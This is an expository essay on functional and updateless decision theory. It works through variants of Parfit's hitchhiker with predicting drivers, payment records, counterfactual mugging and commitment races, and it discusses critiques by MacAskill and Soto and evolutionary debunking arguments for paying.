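If a hitchhiker who follows FDT has refused to pay 1.5 in the past, a driver who wants to know whether he will pay 3 needs to know how accurately the earlier driver could predict him. He pays any fare up to about 3.3 to a driver who is right 60% of the time, and up to about 8.9 to one who is right 90% of the time. If he refused to pay 1.5 to a driver who he knew could predict him even moderately well, he was probably not following FDT. The amounts alone may be enough to judge someone who simply dislikes parting with money, since a man who won't pay 1.5 for that reason won't pay 3 either.

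The most awkward record is one produced by the same reasoning he uses now, in circumstances he treats as no different from today's. He never faces exactly the same input twice, since each default is added to his record, but this doesn't affect his decision if he never takes the record into account.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a follower of FDT doesn't imagine her decision function giving different answers to the same input on different days. So when the hitchhiker imagines paying today, he must imagine that he also paid on the earlier occasions, even though he remembers keeping the money. If the earlier drivers could read him as well as today's can, FDT still recommends paying, because each trip is worth 6.3 to a man who pays and 1 to a man who defaults.

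But if FDT recommends paying today, it also recommended paying on those earlier occasions, and he didn't. Someone who followed FDT without error could not have this record with drivers who read him so well. He may only think he follows FDT, he may have slipped, or today may differ from those occasions in a way he hasn't noticed. Or perhaps the earlier drivers couldn't read him and today's driver can't either, in which case FDT would recommend keeping the fare again.

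The driver learns most from a record of this kind because she has already seen what his function returns in this situation, which is as good as reading him. But she may not be sure that the situation or the man is the same. Suppose she expects him to default if both are the same, and otherwise gives him the 55% chance of paying that she would give a stranger. She should then refuse him if she thinks there is more than about a 39% chance that both are the same.

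The hitchhiker's past defaults are evidence that he will default again, but not a reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent take the amount she would otherwise have left, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) is convinced that she almost always takes the $1, she sees taking the $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has struck, so she takes the $1. A follower of FDT ignores the correlation and takes the $100. Likewise, a habitual defaulter who follows FDT doesn't refuse to pay merely because paying would be out of character.

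### When a good record removes the reason to pay

A driver who reads faces may also look at the hitchhiker's record. If she does, the record can affect FDT's advice even if he treats his whole past as fixed, because it determines whether she will act on what she sees in his face.

In the population considered here, half the hitchhikers pay 90% of the time and the other half pay 20%. A driver who judges faces correctly 60% of the time has a reason to act on her judgement only if the hitchhiker's record alone puts his chance of paying between 25% and 43%. The table shows FDT's advice to a hitchhiker on his last lift.

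| His record | Chance he pays, judging by the record alone | What the driver does | FDT's advice in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | 77% | Stops, however he looks | Keep the fare |
| None | 55% | Stops, however he looks | Keep the fare |
| One default and one payment | 45% | Stops, however he looks | Keep the fare |
| One default | 28% | Stops if he looks honest | Pay |
| Two defaults | 21% | Refuses, however he looks | No lift, so no choice |

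The man with one default should pay, but only just, because paying is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 to him and defaulting is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The man with a clean record should keep the money, because the driver would have stopped for him anyway. If the driver is right 90% of the time, her judgement of the hitchhiker's face determines whether she stops, and FDT recommends paying, in all five rows.

These percentages assume that few hitchhikers follow FDT. If many men with clean records didn't pay for their last ride, drivers would trust clean records less. Once the chance that a man with a clean record would pay fell below 43%, drivers would start to act on what they saw in such men's faces, and FDT would advise those men to pay.

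### Does it matter how the driver predicts?

If a driver checks only a list of defaulters, her decision doesn't seem to depend on how the hitchhiker reasons today. On his last lift, FDT and CDT then both recommend keeping the fare. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects to a theory whose advice depends in this way on how the prediction is made.

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting someone don't involve running or representing their reasoning. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only how the agent acted in the past, or that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would then treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. This is awkward for FDT, because the intuition that one should take only one box was supposed to be a main reason for adopting it.

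There is also no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. MacAskill imagines a physical trait that makes people take one box and also causes money to be in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. If another agent instead sees the trait and puts the money in the box, a defender of FDT will presumably want to recommend taking one box, although the trait still determines where the money goes. If we make a very simple intermediary gradually more sophisticated, FDT's advice must switch at some point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny change could matter so much.

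Drivers can vary in the same way. Suppose two drivers each predict nine hitchhikers in ten correctly. One uses a table of how often people with various records pay. The other uses the same records to work out how a hitchhiker thinks, then works through the decision he will make at the cash machine. On his last lift, a follower of FDT with a clean record pays the second driver but not the first. A third driver might notice that he pays only when others could hear about it, and infer that he won't pay this time. It is hard to say whether she has modelled his reasoning or just found a better correlation.

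The driver with the table and the driver who follows the hitchhiker's reasoning are equally accurate about hitchhikers in general, but not about a man who is wondering whether to default. If he decides to keep the fare, the driver with the table still expects him to pay, while the other driver probably foresees the default. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test that separates such cases without assuming FDT. They ask whether a follower of CDT would bind himself in advance if he had the chance. Before the predictor examined him, he would bind himself to take one box, but he wouldn't bind himself to give up smoking because of a lesion that smoking doesn't cause. In the desert, he would bind himself to pay for his last lift if the driver was going to work through his reasoning, but not if the driver was going to use the table, because binding himself wouldn't change his record.

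So even a causal theorist has grounds to distinguish the two drivers. Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes when the predictor relies on a correlation. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction. That is a reasonable objection in Newcomb's problem, but it is weaker in the hitchhiker's case, because a selfish man on his last lift has no obvious reason to pay a driver who would have stopped whatever the man was planning.

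The switch in FDT's advice is less worrying than it looks, because other theories' advice switches too. If drivers exclude defaulters forever, a follower of CDT pays at a discount factor of 0.31 and defaults at 0.29. Near the threshold, he gains about the same whether he pays or defaults. A jump in the value of an option would be much stranger.

The values can also change gradually in FDT if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the link between prediction and act but doesn't remove it. Suppose the driver stops with probability 0.9 if the hitchhiker's function returns "pay" and with probability *z* if it returns "default". Paying is worth 6.3 to the hitchhiker and defaulting is worth 10*z*, so he should pay if *z* is at most 0.63. *z* is 0.9 for a driver with a table who stops nine times in ten whatever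 the hitchhiker plans, and 0.1 for one who follows the hitchhiker's reasoning accurately. As drivers get better at following his reasoning, the value of defaulting falls smoothly from 9 to 1.

He may also be unsure which driver he has. If he thinks she follows his reasoning with probability *r* and otherwise uses the table, defaulting is worth 9 − 8*r*, and he should pay if *r* is at least about 34%. Here *r* has to be the probability he would have given before she stopped, since FDT doesn't take the lift as given.

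This reply assumes that *z* has a definite value. If his function returns "pay", then *z* is the probability that she would have stopped in a logically impossible situation. MacAskill argues that without an account of such situations, FDT is more a "promissory note" than a new decision theory.

In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for FDT's success to problems where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the current dilemma. If a driver refuses a hitchhiker because of something he did last year, the outcome also depends on his past behaviour. He can still use FDT to decide what to do, but the claim that its followers do better than others doesn't cover his case.

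### When do two systems compute the same function?

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if people abroad use it to mark positive numbers. He thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that the same goes for how we interpret the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

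Allowing many interpretations at once creates another difficulty. Some part of the economy might happen to match the agent's decision function under a suitable translation. If he imagined his function returning something else, he would then also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to his choice.

In his reply to the essay, Demski says that these problems affect other decision theories as well. EDT, for example, runs into serious trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. He adds that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that updateless decision theory gives a more concrete version of the main ideas. His reply suggests that switching to EDT wouldn't necessarily get rid of the problem, but it leaves open which systems a follower of FDT should count as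 computing his function.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a closely related question, how to infer the graph of what depends on what that their formula needs, is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal dependence from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people nevertheless have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take it into account.

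That ability is often enough for a hitchhiker when a driver is studying his face, because he knows that his face shows what he expects himself to do. His record is harder to interpret, because he has to decide whether his past self, in earning it, was making the same choice he is making today.

Suppose the hitchhiker has paid 3 for each of ten lifts and now owes 3 for his eleventh and last. The driver stopped because of his clean record. If he describes his situation as "in town and owing 3", it is the same as the ten times before. If his function returned "default" for that input, he would have defaulted from the start, and no driver with a list would have stopped for him today. FDT therefore recommends paying, and the list works much like the display of a second calculator running the same function. If he describes his situation as "in town, owing 3, on my last lift", his function has never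 had this input before. Its output now has no bearing on the ten earlier payments, so FDT recommends keeping the fare.

The longer description seems right if he takes into account that this is his last lift, and the shorter one if he doesn't. But whether to take that into account is part of what he is deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, a rule that covers every possible input. They leave that version aside because it makes no difference to the dilemmas they discuss, none of which involves a hitchhiker with a record.

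## How does updateless decision theory choose, and where does it differ from functional decision theory?

The hitchhiker who owed the fare for his eleventh and last lift had to decide whether "this is my last lift" belonged in the description of his situation. Under the later version of updateless decision theory (UDT), he doesn't have to settle that first. He compares whole policies, such as paying every fare or paying the first ten and keeping the last. If drivers check only a list of defaulters, the first policy earns him 77 and the second 80, so he keeps the last fare. If each driver accurately predicts whether he will pay her, the second policy loses him the eleventh lift and earns him only 70, so he pays every fare.

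### Leaving the observation out

Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm *S*, whose input *x* consists of all its memories and sense data. For each possible output, the algorithm works out what would follow wherever the world contains *S* running on *x*, or anything logically equivalent to it. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the notation used so far, UDT 1.0 chooses the act *a* that maximises

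E(*U* | *S*(*x*) = *a*).

Here *S*(*x*) = *a* means that the algorithm returns *a* if it receives *x*, whether or not *x* has happened. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum, describes this formula as that of evidential decision theory (EDT) with the observation dropped.

Suppose a driver picks up one man in a hundred regardless of whether he would pay, and otherwise stops only for men who would pay, whom she always recognises. Among the men who reach town, those who keep the fare get 10 and those who pay get 7. But a man who would keep the fare reaches town on only one trip in a hundred, so he averages 0.1 per trip. A follower of EDT who is already in town compares 10 with 7, while a follower of UDT compares 0.1 with 7, because he still counts the trips on which he is left in the desert.

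Dai's first example is harder to accept. In "counterfactual mugging", an imaginary predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives him $10,000, but only if it predicts that he would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now brings him nothing, whereas the hitchhiker had at least received his lift. An agent who starts with $100 and would pay ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050 if Omega predicts accurately. One who would refuse keeps his $100 either way. A follower of UDT therefore pays. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and EDT refuse, although according to LessWrong they would have agreed to pay if asked early enough.

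A follower of UDT can still learn from evidence. Another of Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one by one. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and scores points for accuracy. The best output for each sequence of earlier draws is the share of red balls among those left, which is also what ordinary Bayesian updating gives. Similarly, a hitchhiker's policy could be to pay only in districts where he has seen drivers turn defaulters away, because what he has seen is part of the policy's input.

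### Two payments that only help together

Suppose a driver offers a lift into town today and a lift back tomorrow, at 3 each. She offers both lifts or neither, and only to a man she expects to pay both times. Her predictions are wrong 1% of the time.

| What he would do | Chance of the offer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for both | 99% | 13.86 |
| Pay for one only | 1% | 0.17 |
| Pay for neither | 1% | 0.20 |

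UDT 1.0 selects his output for each day's input separately. If he is sure that he would keep tomorrow's fare, paying today lowers his average from 0.20 to 0.17, so he keeps today's fare too. The same reasoning applies tomorrow, so each refusal is the best choice given the other, and he almost never gets the offer. But if he is sure that he would pay tomorrow, he pays today as well. UDT 1.0 allows both outcomes and doesn't determine which he should expect.

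Dai noticed this kind of fault and published a correction in February 2010. In LessWrong's example, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and offers him a choice of $10 or $20. She also simulates what he would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays him nothing if the two answers differ. If he treats the two answers as independent, he should ask for $20 only if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that he would have asked for $20 after the other result. If he thinks the chance is lower, UDT 1.0 selects $10.

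In the corrected version, UDT 1.1, the agent first finds the policy π that maximises

E(*U* | *S* = π)

and then does whatever π prescribes for his actual observation *x*. With the coin, he always asks for $20. With the two lifts, he picks the highest payoff in the table and pays both times.

At these stakes, a hitchhiker would need rather extreme beliefs to get stuck not paying. If his two choices are independent and he gives himself even a 0.3% chance of paying tomorrow, paying today is the better choice. He gains 13.69 if he would pay tomorrow and loses only 0.03 if he wouldn't. He could also take today's payment as evidence that he will pay tomorrow, which would strengthen the case for paying today. Such reasoning doesn't help in the game Dai used for the correction, where two copies of an agent receive different inputs and must give different outputs, because the more the copies expect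 to answer alike, the worse they expect to do.

The two versions agree when each payment adds its own separate amount to the total, because the hitchhiker can then find the best policy by improving one act at a time. But there are soon too many policies to compare directly. A man who gets twenty lifts could face any of about a million records along the way, which allows about 2 to the power of a million policies. UDT 1.1 is therefore better understood as a standard for judging choices than as a procedure that anyone could carry out.

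### Two rides

Suppose the hitchhiker needs exactly two lifts and values both equally. The table gives his total payoff for three pairs of drivers. In the first two columns, the first driver stops for anyone without a record. In the last column, both drivers predict perfectly and ignore records.

| His plan | Second driver reads only the record | Second driver wants a clean record and predicts him | Both drivers only predict him |
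|---|---|---|---|
| Pay twice | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Pay, then default | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Default, then pay | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Default twice | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With a second driver who reads only the record, all the theories recommend paying first and defaulting on the last ride. The first payment causes the second lift, and nothing depends on the second payment. (This assumes that she doesn't stop to ask why anyone would pay for a last lift. If she did, backward induction would apply.)

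If both drivers only predict what the hitchhiker will do, a follower of CDT or EDT would keep the second fare, so the second driver refuses him. Paying the first driver then can't get him anything either, so he would keep that fare too. The first driver also refuses him, and he ends up with 0. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) or UDT pays both drivers and gets 14.

The middle column is closer to how a careful driver would behave. Here a follower of CDT or EDT defaults on the first ride and gets 10. The second driver will check his record, but a clean one is no use to him because she can tell that he would keep her fare. A follower of FDT or UDT would pay her, which makes a clean record worth 7 to him, so he pays the first driver as well and ends with 14.

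UDT 1.0 can reach this result too, but it matters which payment the hitchhiker considers first. Looking only at the first payment, he should make it if he thinks he would pay for the second lift with probability at least 3/7. The second payment is worth making as long as there is any chance that he made the first. If he decides to make the second payment before he considers the first, he can count on that decision when he does.

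### What separates UDT from FDT

The theories' formulas can be written in the same form, with *O* for what the agent has observed:

- EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*, *O* = *x*).
- CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | do(*A* = *a*), *O* = *x*).
- FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).
- UDT 1.0: choose the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *S*(*x*) = *a*).
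- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E(*U* | *S* = π), then do π(*x*).

FDT's formula, like UDT's, does not condition on the observation *x*, even though only UDT is called "updateless". In FDT and UDT 1.0, *x* only identifies which output the agent is choosing, and in UDT 1.1 he uses it to look up the right entry in his policy. FDT therefore also recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, if the agent's graph *G* makes Omega's prediction depend on his decision function.

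UDT and FDT each have a version that selects acts and a version that selects policies, so that choice doesn't really divide the two theories either. FDT's published formula selects acts and has the same fault as UDT 1.0. When there is a return trip, a follower of the formula who is sure that he would keep one fare also keeps the other, unless his graph links the two outputs. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer selects policies, so its follower pays for both lifts, as a follower of UDT 1.1 does. They say in a footnote that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents.

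The remaining difference is that a follower of UDT conditions on his algorithm's output, asking what he should expect if he learned that it returned a certain output, while a follower of FDT sets the output by intervening on his graph. Nate Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, says that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on such graphs and hopes for an account based on conditioning.

Even this difference depends partly on how FDT is formulated. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on the output, but they leave it aside because nobody has defined conditional probabilities for logical statements that are false. Dai's formula has the same gap. He assumes that the algorithm has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities, and leaves how it would work as an open problem.

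The two approaches can recommend different choices when a hitchhiker's choice is evidence about something it doesn't influence. Suppose a driver stops for everyone with a coastal accent and for nobody else. Half of all hitchhikers have the accent. Of these, 90% would pay, compared with 10% of the rest. A hitchhiker who follows FDT uses a graph in which his accent doesn't depend on his decision function. He therefore values paying at 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 and defaulting at 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he keeps the fare. A hitchhiker who conditions on his output, and for whom it is evidence about his accent, values paying at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and defaulting at 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he pays.

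Whether a follower of UDT would pay this driver depends on his *prior*, the beliefs he held before observing anything. If he already knew how his algorithm works, he might learn nothing more from its output about where he grew up, and he would then keep the fare too. LessWrong makes a similar point about EDT in counterfactual mugging: an agent needn't believe that his choice is correlated with Omega's simulation of him, though the usual description of the problem assumes that it is. When a driver accurately predicts what the hitchhiker will do, UDT and FDT both treat her prediction as varying with his choice, so he should pay under either theory.

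### After a default he would never have made

A policy specifies what the hitchhiker does with every possible record, including records he would never have if he followed it. Suppose all drivers predict him perfectly and his discount factor is 0.9. Then "always pay" and "always pay, but if I ever default, keep every fare after that" are worth the same to him, 70, because he never defaults under either policy. UDT 1.1 gives him no reason to prefer one to the other, so it doesn't determine what he should do if he finds a default on his record.

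A small chance of accidents breaks the tie. Suppose he loses his wallet on 1% of trips, and drivers stop for any man who is willing to pay. "Always pay" is then worth 70.3. Under the other policy, every driver refuses him after the first accident, so that policy is worth only 64.5. Under UDT 1.1, he therefore keeps paying after a default. He also does so when drivers only read records and refuse a defaulter once, if he is patient enough to pay them in the first place.

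A default that he can't explain as an accident is harder to deal with. He followed a policy of paying, or thought he did, but he remembers keeping the money. *Open-minded updatelessness* contains a rule that would help, although it was written for agents who discover a possibility they had never thought of. Such an agent reconsiders his policy from the standpoint he held at the start, but compares only the policies that match what he has done so far. The hitchhiker would discard every policy under which he paid on the day he defaulted. Among the rest, paying from now on is best if drivers can predict him.

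When the hitchhiker has a default on record, FDT requires him to imagine that he paid on the earlier occasions too. UDT avoids this difficulty because the default is part of today's input. Today's input therefore differs from the earlier one, and his policy can prescribe different acts for the two without contradiction.

*Open-minded updatelessness* also considers plans that turn out to be impossible. If a hitchhiker refuses ever to revise his policy of paying in cash, and the town has abolished cash, he has no instructions he can follow. He could revise the policy just this once or do whatever comes closest to it, perhaps paying by card.

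### Forgiving other people's defaults

Suppose the driver follows UDT, and a man who once failed to pay her is back at the roadside. LessWrong discusses a similar case, in which Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob has stolen something small. Under CDT she lets it go, because revenge would now only leave her worse off. Standard game theory therefore rules out her threat, even though Bob wouldn't have stolen from someone known to carry out such threats. Under UDT, Alice may take revenge if few people steal from those who take revenge.

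Suppose Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 20 from taking revenge. If people would steal from her 30% of the time if she were forgiving and 5% of the time if she were vengeful, she would lose 3 on average by being forgiving and 1.5 by being vengeful. If vengefulness only reduced thefts to 15%, she would lose 4.5 on average by being vengeful, so she should forgive.

UDT can favour a milder threat over a harsher one when both work. Suppose the driver meets the same hitchhiker on every trip, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and he loses his wallet 5% of the time. If she never penalised him, he would never pay. Refusing him for ever after one unpaid fare makes him pay whenever he can, and is worth 12.8 to her. Refusing him once and then starting afresh also makes him pay whenever he can, but is worth 17.7, so of these policies UDT recommends the single refusal. She should carry it out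 even if she believes his story about the wallet and would gain 2 by picking him up.

If the hitchhiker defaulted on someone else before he could have known or guessed how the driver would treat defaulters, her policy couldn't have deterred him. She then needs to consider only what she can infer from that default about whether he will pay today, and whether refusing him would deter anyone else.

### Why the starting beliefs matter

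Suppose a hitchhiker will certainly pay any fare he agrees to. Some drivers can predict the highest fare he would accept, and they charge him 9 if he would accept it and 3 if he wouldn't. Others are stubborn and ask everyone for 9. Let *s* be his prior probability that a driver is stubborn. If his policy is to accept 9, he gets 1 with either kind of driver. If his policy is to refuse anything above 3, he gets 7 with a driver who predicts him and 0 with a stubborn one, who leaves him behind, for an average of 7(1 − *s*). Refusing is the better policy if *s* is below 6/7.

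A man with *s* = 0.8 therefore adopts the policy of refusing. When a driver asks him for 9, he can be certain that she is stubborn, because a driver who predicted him would have asked for 3. He refuses, even though accepting would leave him 1 better off than a night in the desert. A man who started with *s* = 0.9 accepts the same offer from the same driver. Both men know she is stubborn, and they differ only in what they believed before they met her.

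This example adapts a game of Chicken from *Open-minded updatelessness*, in which one player predicts the other but may be a "crazy" type who never gives way. *Open-minded updatelessness* then considers what should happen if the second player had never thought of the crazy type. The equivalent in the desert is a hitchhiker who assumed that every driver would predict him, until one asked for 9. He could ignore the new possibility and keep refusing, which is clearly bad if most drivers are stubborn. Or he could ask what value of *s* he should have started with and adopt the policy that would have been best then.

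Under the second approach, a driver who can predict him can exploit him by asking for 9 just to make him think of stubborn drivers. If his revised value of *s* is above 6/7, he accepts, and she gets 6 more from him than she otherwise would have. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation while also doing what is best by his revised prior. It favours doing what is best by that prior and accepting that others will sometimes exploit this.

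The hitchhiker also has to choose a date for the prior, because he wasn't born with beliefs about drivers. He pays a driver who can predict him if he uses the prior he held before today's driver looked at him, but he keeps the fare if he uses the one he held on the road into town, when the lift was already a settled fact. If the prior dates from before his earlier defaults, he treats them as results of a policy he might have chosen differently, whereas with a later prior he treats them as fixed facts.

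### Soto's objection

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues against the hope that very advanced AI systems will avoid conflicts simply by being updateless. He thinks every agent faces a trade-off. An agent that acts on what it learns about others can respond well to them, but they can exploit that dependence. It can prevent this by ignoring what it learns, but then it may be stuck with a plan based on poor information.

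Two updateless agents can do badly together. Suppose the driver and the hitchhiker each decide in advance whether to stand firm or be ready to give way. If only one stands firm, that person gets the fare they want, which is 3 for the hitchhiker and 9 for the driver. If both are ready to give way, they settle on 6. If both stand firm, the hitchhiker doesn't get a lift.

| | She gives way | She stands firm |
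|---|---|---|
| He gives way | He gets 4, she gets 5 | He gets 1, she gets 8 |
| He stands firm | He gets 7, she gets 2 | Both get 0 |

He prefers to stand firm if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she will give way, and she prefers to if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that he will give way. If each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the other will give way, both stand firm and lose a lift worth 9 to them jointly. Each also has a reason to commit before learning that the other has done so, which is why such situations are called "commitment races".

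Defenders of updatelessness reply that it doesn't require anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent can learn everything and respond to it as his earlier self would have wanted, so knowledge can't hurt him. A follower of EDT does have reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full.

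Soto accepts that updateless agents can learn, but he objects that they must still decide how far their acts should depend on what they learn, and that agents with different priors will decide this differently. The reply shows that each agent does well as judged by its own prior, but two such agents can still end up with incompatible policies, as they do in the table. The objection is weaker in the original hitchhiker problem, where the fare is fixed and a policy of paying suits both sides.

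Another criticism concerns policies of cooperating with one's own kind. Suppose a driver always stops for men who seem to reason as she does. If she never revises her opinion of a man, an impostor can keep taking rides without paying. If she treats a single failure to pay as proof that he isn't one of her kind, she never stops for him again. Her policy then amounts to permanent retaliation, and it seems she might as well have looked only at his payment record.

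That conclusion holds if a default is conclusive and she has no other way to recognise an impostor. A driver who can read him well refuses him before his first default, while a policy of retaliation can only take effect afterwards. A default is also not conclusive if honest people have accidents. Suppose men of her kind fail to pay 5% of the time and others 80% of the time. If 90% of hitchhikers are of her kind, a man with one default still has a 47% chance of paying next time, so she gives him a lift, though after two defaults in a row the chance is only about 23%. If only half are of her kind, the chance is about 24% after one default, and she refuses him from then on.

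### Updating on some things only

Soto describes a range of theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, in which agents update on some kinds of information but not others. He doubts that any simple rule will correctly separate the two in every case, but he thinks agents may find some kinds of information that are usually safe to act on.

In one proposal, a simple reasoner that learns slowly chooses the policies, and a more capable one carries them out for a long time. In the short run, the agent acts as though it had committed itself, but the simple reasoner eventually replaces a policy that keeps failing. A hitchhiker could do something similar by reviewing his rule about fares once a year, and never at the cash machine.

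Under another proposal, an agent measures how much its act could influence earlier events, and follows its original plan only if that influence is large compared with the chance of being in its present situation. If the hitchhiker weighs a better chance of a lift against the fare in this way, he should pay when the driver can read him with more than about 59% accuracy, the same threshold as under FDT. If she is less accurate, he should treat the lift as settled and keep the money.

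The hitchhiker needs very little updatelessness to get his lifts. He could use everything he knew up to the moment the driver looked at him, including what earlier drivers did, and ignore only the fact that she then stopped. He would still pay any driver who predicted him accurately. If he learned from experience that most drivers were stubborn about the fare, he would start to accept 9.

But a driver who expects to meet him again could exploit even this much learning. If she asks for 9 and he refuses ten times before giving in, she forgoes ten profits of 2. She then earns 8 per trip instead of 2, which makes up her losses by the fourth trip. If he never learned, she would have no reason to ask for 9, but he would also turn down every driver who really was stubborn.

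## Does paying in the one-off problem make sense only because real dealings repeat?

Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay even if he will never need another lift. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that feeling when they ask why some philosophers would pay the driver yet take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. But nearly everyone who has the feeling grew up among people they expected to meet again, so they may be applying a good rule for repeated dealings to a case where it no longer benefits them.

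### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to the hitchhiker, it has four premises:

1. People acquired the sense that they should repay favours, through natural selection and experience, in places where defaulting usually cost them something later.
2. They would have acquired it there whether or not paying is rational when no later cost follows.
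3. The one-off problem removes those costs, because the hitchhiker will never meet the driver again and nobody else will hear what he did.
4. If people would have a feeling whether or not a claim is true, the feeling is no evidence for the claim.

So our sense that he should pay is no evidence that paying is rational in the one-off problem, though this doesn't show that paying is irrational. Someone with another argument for paying can accept the debunking argument and lose only the support of intuition.

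The fourth premise can also be used against CDT. A follower of CDT finds it obvious that nothing the hitchhiker does in town can matter to a lift he has already had. But people formed that intuition in ordinary life too, where hardly anything they dealt with had accurately predicted what they would do. If we set aside everyday intuitions when we judge unfamiliar cases, we may have to set aside this one as well as the intuition in favour of paying.

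### Betting on a second meeting

The first two premises would be more plausible if generosity towards strangers could evolve from repeated dealings alone. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested this with computer simulations. In each generation, 500 agents formed random pairs and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some pairs played one round, and others continued for a random number of rounds. Agents had no information about which kind of pair they were in except a number that tended to be higher in repeated pairs, much as a stranger with a local accent is more likely to turn up again.

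An agent that chose to cooperate did so in the first round and then copied its partner's last move, while one that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents that earned more tended to leave more offspring, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

In the first set of simulations, every agent worked out correctly whether its pair was more likely to be one-off or repeated. Evolution could change only how often an agent cooperated given that belief. Agents in the first generation almost never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off. The table shows what evolved when half of all pairs were one-off and an agent gave up 1 to give its partner 3.

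| Chance that a belief in a one-off encounter is wrong | Average length of repeated dealings | Cooperation by agents with that belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent believes an encounter is one-off, and its partner is going to cooperate. If the belief is right, the agent gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. If there are in fact ten rounds, cooperating earns it 2 in each, or 20 in total, whereas defecting earns it 3 in the first round and nothing after that. With a 16% chance of ten rounds, the expected gain from cooperating is about 2.7 (16% of 17), which easily outweighs the expected loss of about 0.8 (84% of 1).

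In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but evolution could change how much evidence they needed to believe an encounter was one-off. They came to need so much that they cooperated in about 60% of the encounters that really were one-off and defected in only 1% of the repeated ones.

These results held when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and never forgave a defection. Generosity failed to evolve mainly where even repeated dealings didn't favour cooperation, because they were too short or cooperation brought too little benefit. The model left out reputation among third parties, which Delton and colleagues expect would make defecting even more harmful to the defector.

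The hitchhiker chooses after the driver rather than at the same time, but he faces a similarly lopsided bet. Suppose that drivers never give defaulters another lift, and that if he needs any more lifts, he will need ten. Those ten lifts are worth 70 to him, so he should pay 3 today if there is at least a 4.3% chance that he will need them. A follower of CDT therefore pays even if he is 95% sure that this is his last lift. Most real hitchhikers can't be much surer than that, so they don't need a new decision theory to justify paying.

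In the thought experiment the hitchhiker is supposed to be certain that the encounter is one-off, but readers may accept this and still react as if he weren't. Delton and colleagues note that people can sincerely say they believe something while their behaviour depends on an unconscious assessment that needs stronger evidence. They cite experiments in which people became more generous when drawings of eyes were nearby, and less generous when they could see for themselves that nobody would identify them.

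The simulations show that repeated dealings alone could have produced the feeling, but not that they did. The number an agent saw was unrelated to its partner's strategy, so the agent could not tell in advance whether the partner would defect, whereas people can sometimes tell from someone's face.

### A cost that comes before the default

The third premise is therefore only partly true. In the one-off problem, defaulting has no later consequences for the hitchhiker, but the driver may still refuse him if she can tell that he won't pay. Topper called this an instantaneous reputational cost. If she predicts well enough, hitchhikers who would pay do better even on a single trip.

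The second premise may also fail. If our ancestors often dealt with people who could read their intentions, our sense that we should pay may have developed partly because those who wouldn't pay were refused help. That can still happen in the one-off problem, so our sense that we should pay would be some evidence about what to do there.

Silas Barta argues for a history of this kind in the LessWrong essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* In Barta's version, the fare is one cent and the driver is the perfect predictor Omega, so anyone who wakes up in town must be someone who would pay. Barta calls this a "Parfitian filter" because only certain kinds of mind get through it. On this view, humans descend from creatures that passed many such filters, so they are inclined to do some things that bring them no later benefit. They experience this inclination as a sense of what they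 ought to do.

An early comment on the essay gives a more conventional explanation. Natural selection may have left people with ordinary decision-making but made them bad at hiding lies, fairly good at spotting them and reluctant to break promises. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that he means it, and in town the hitchhiker pays because breaking his word would feel worse than losing the money. A follower of CDT also pays if breaking the promise would be worse for him than a loss of 3.

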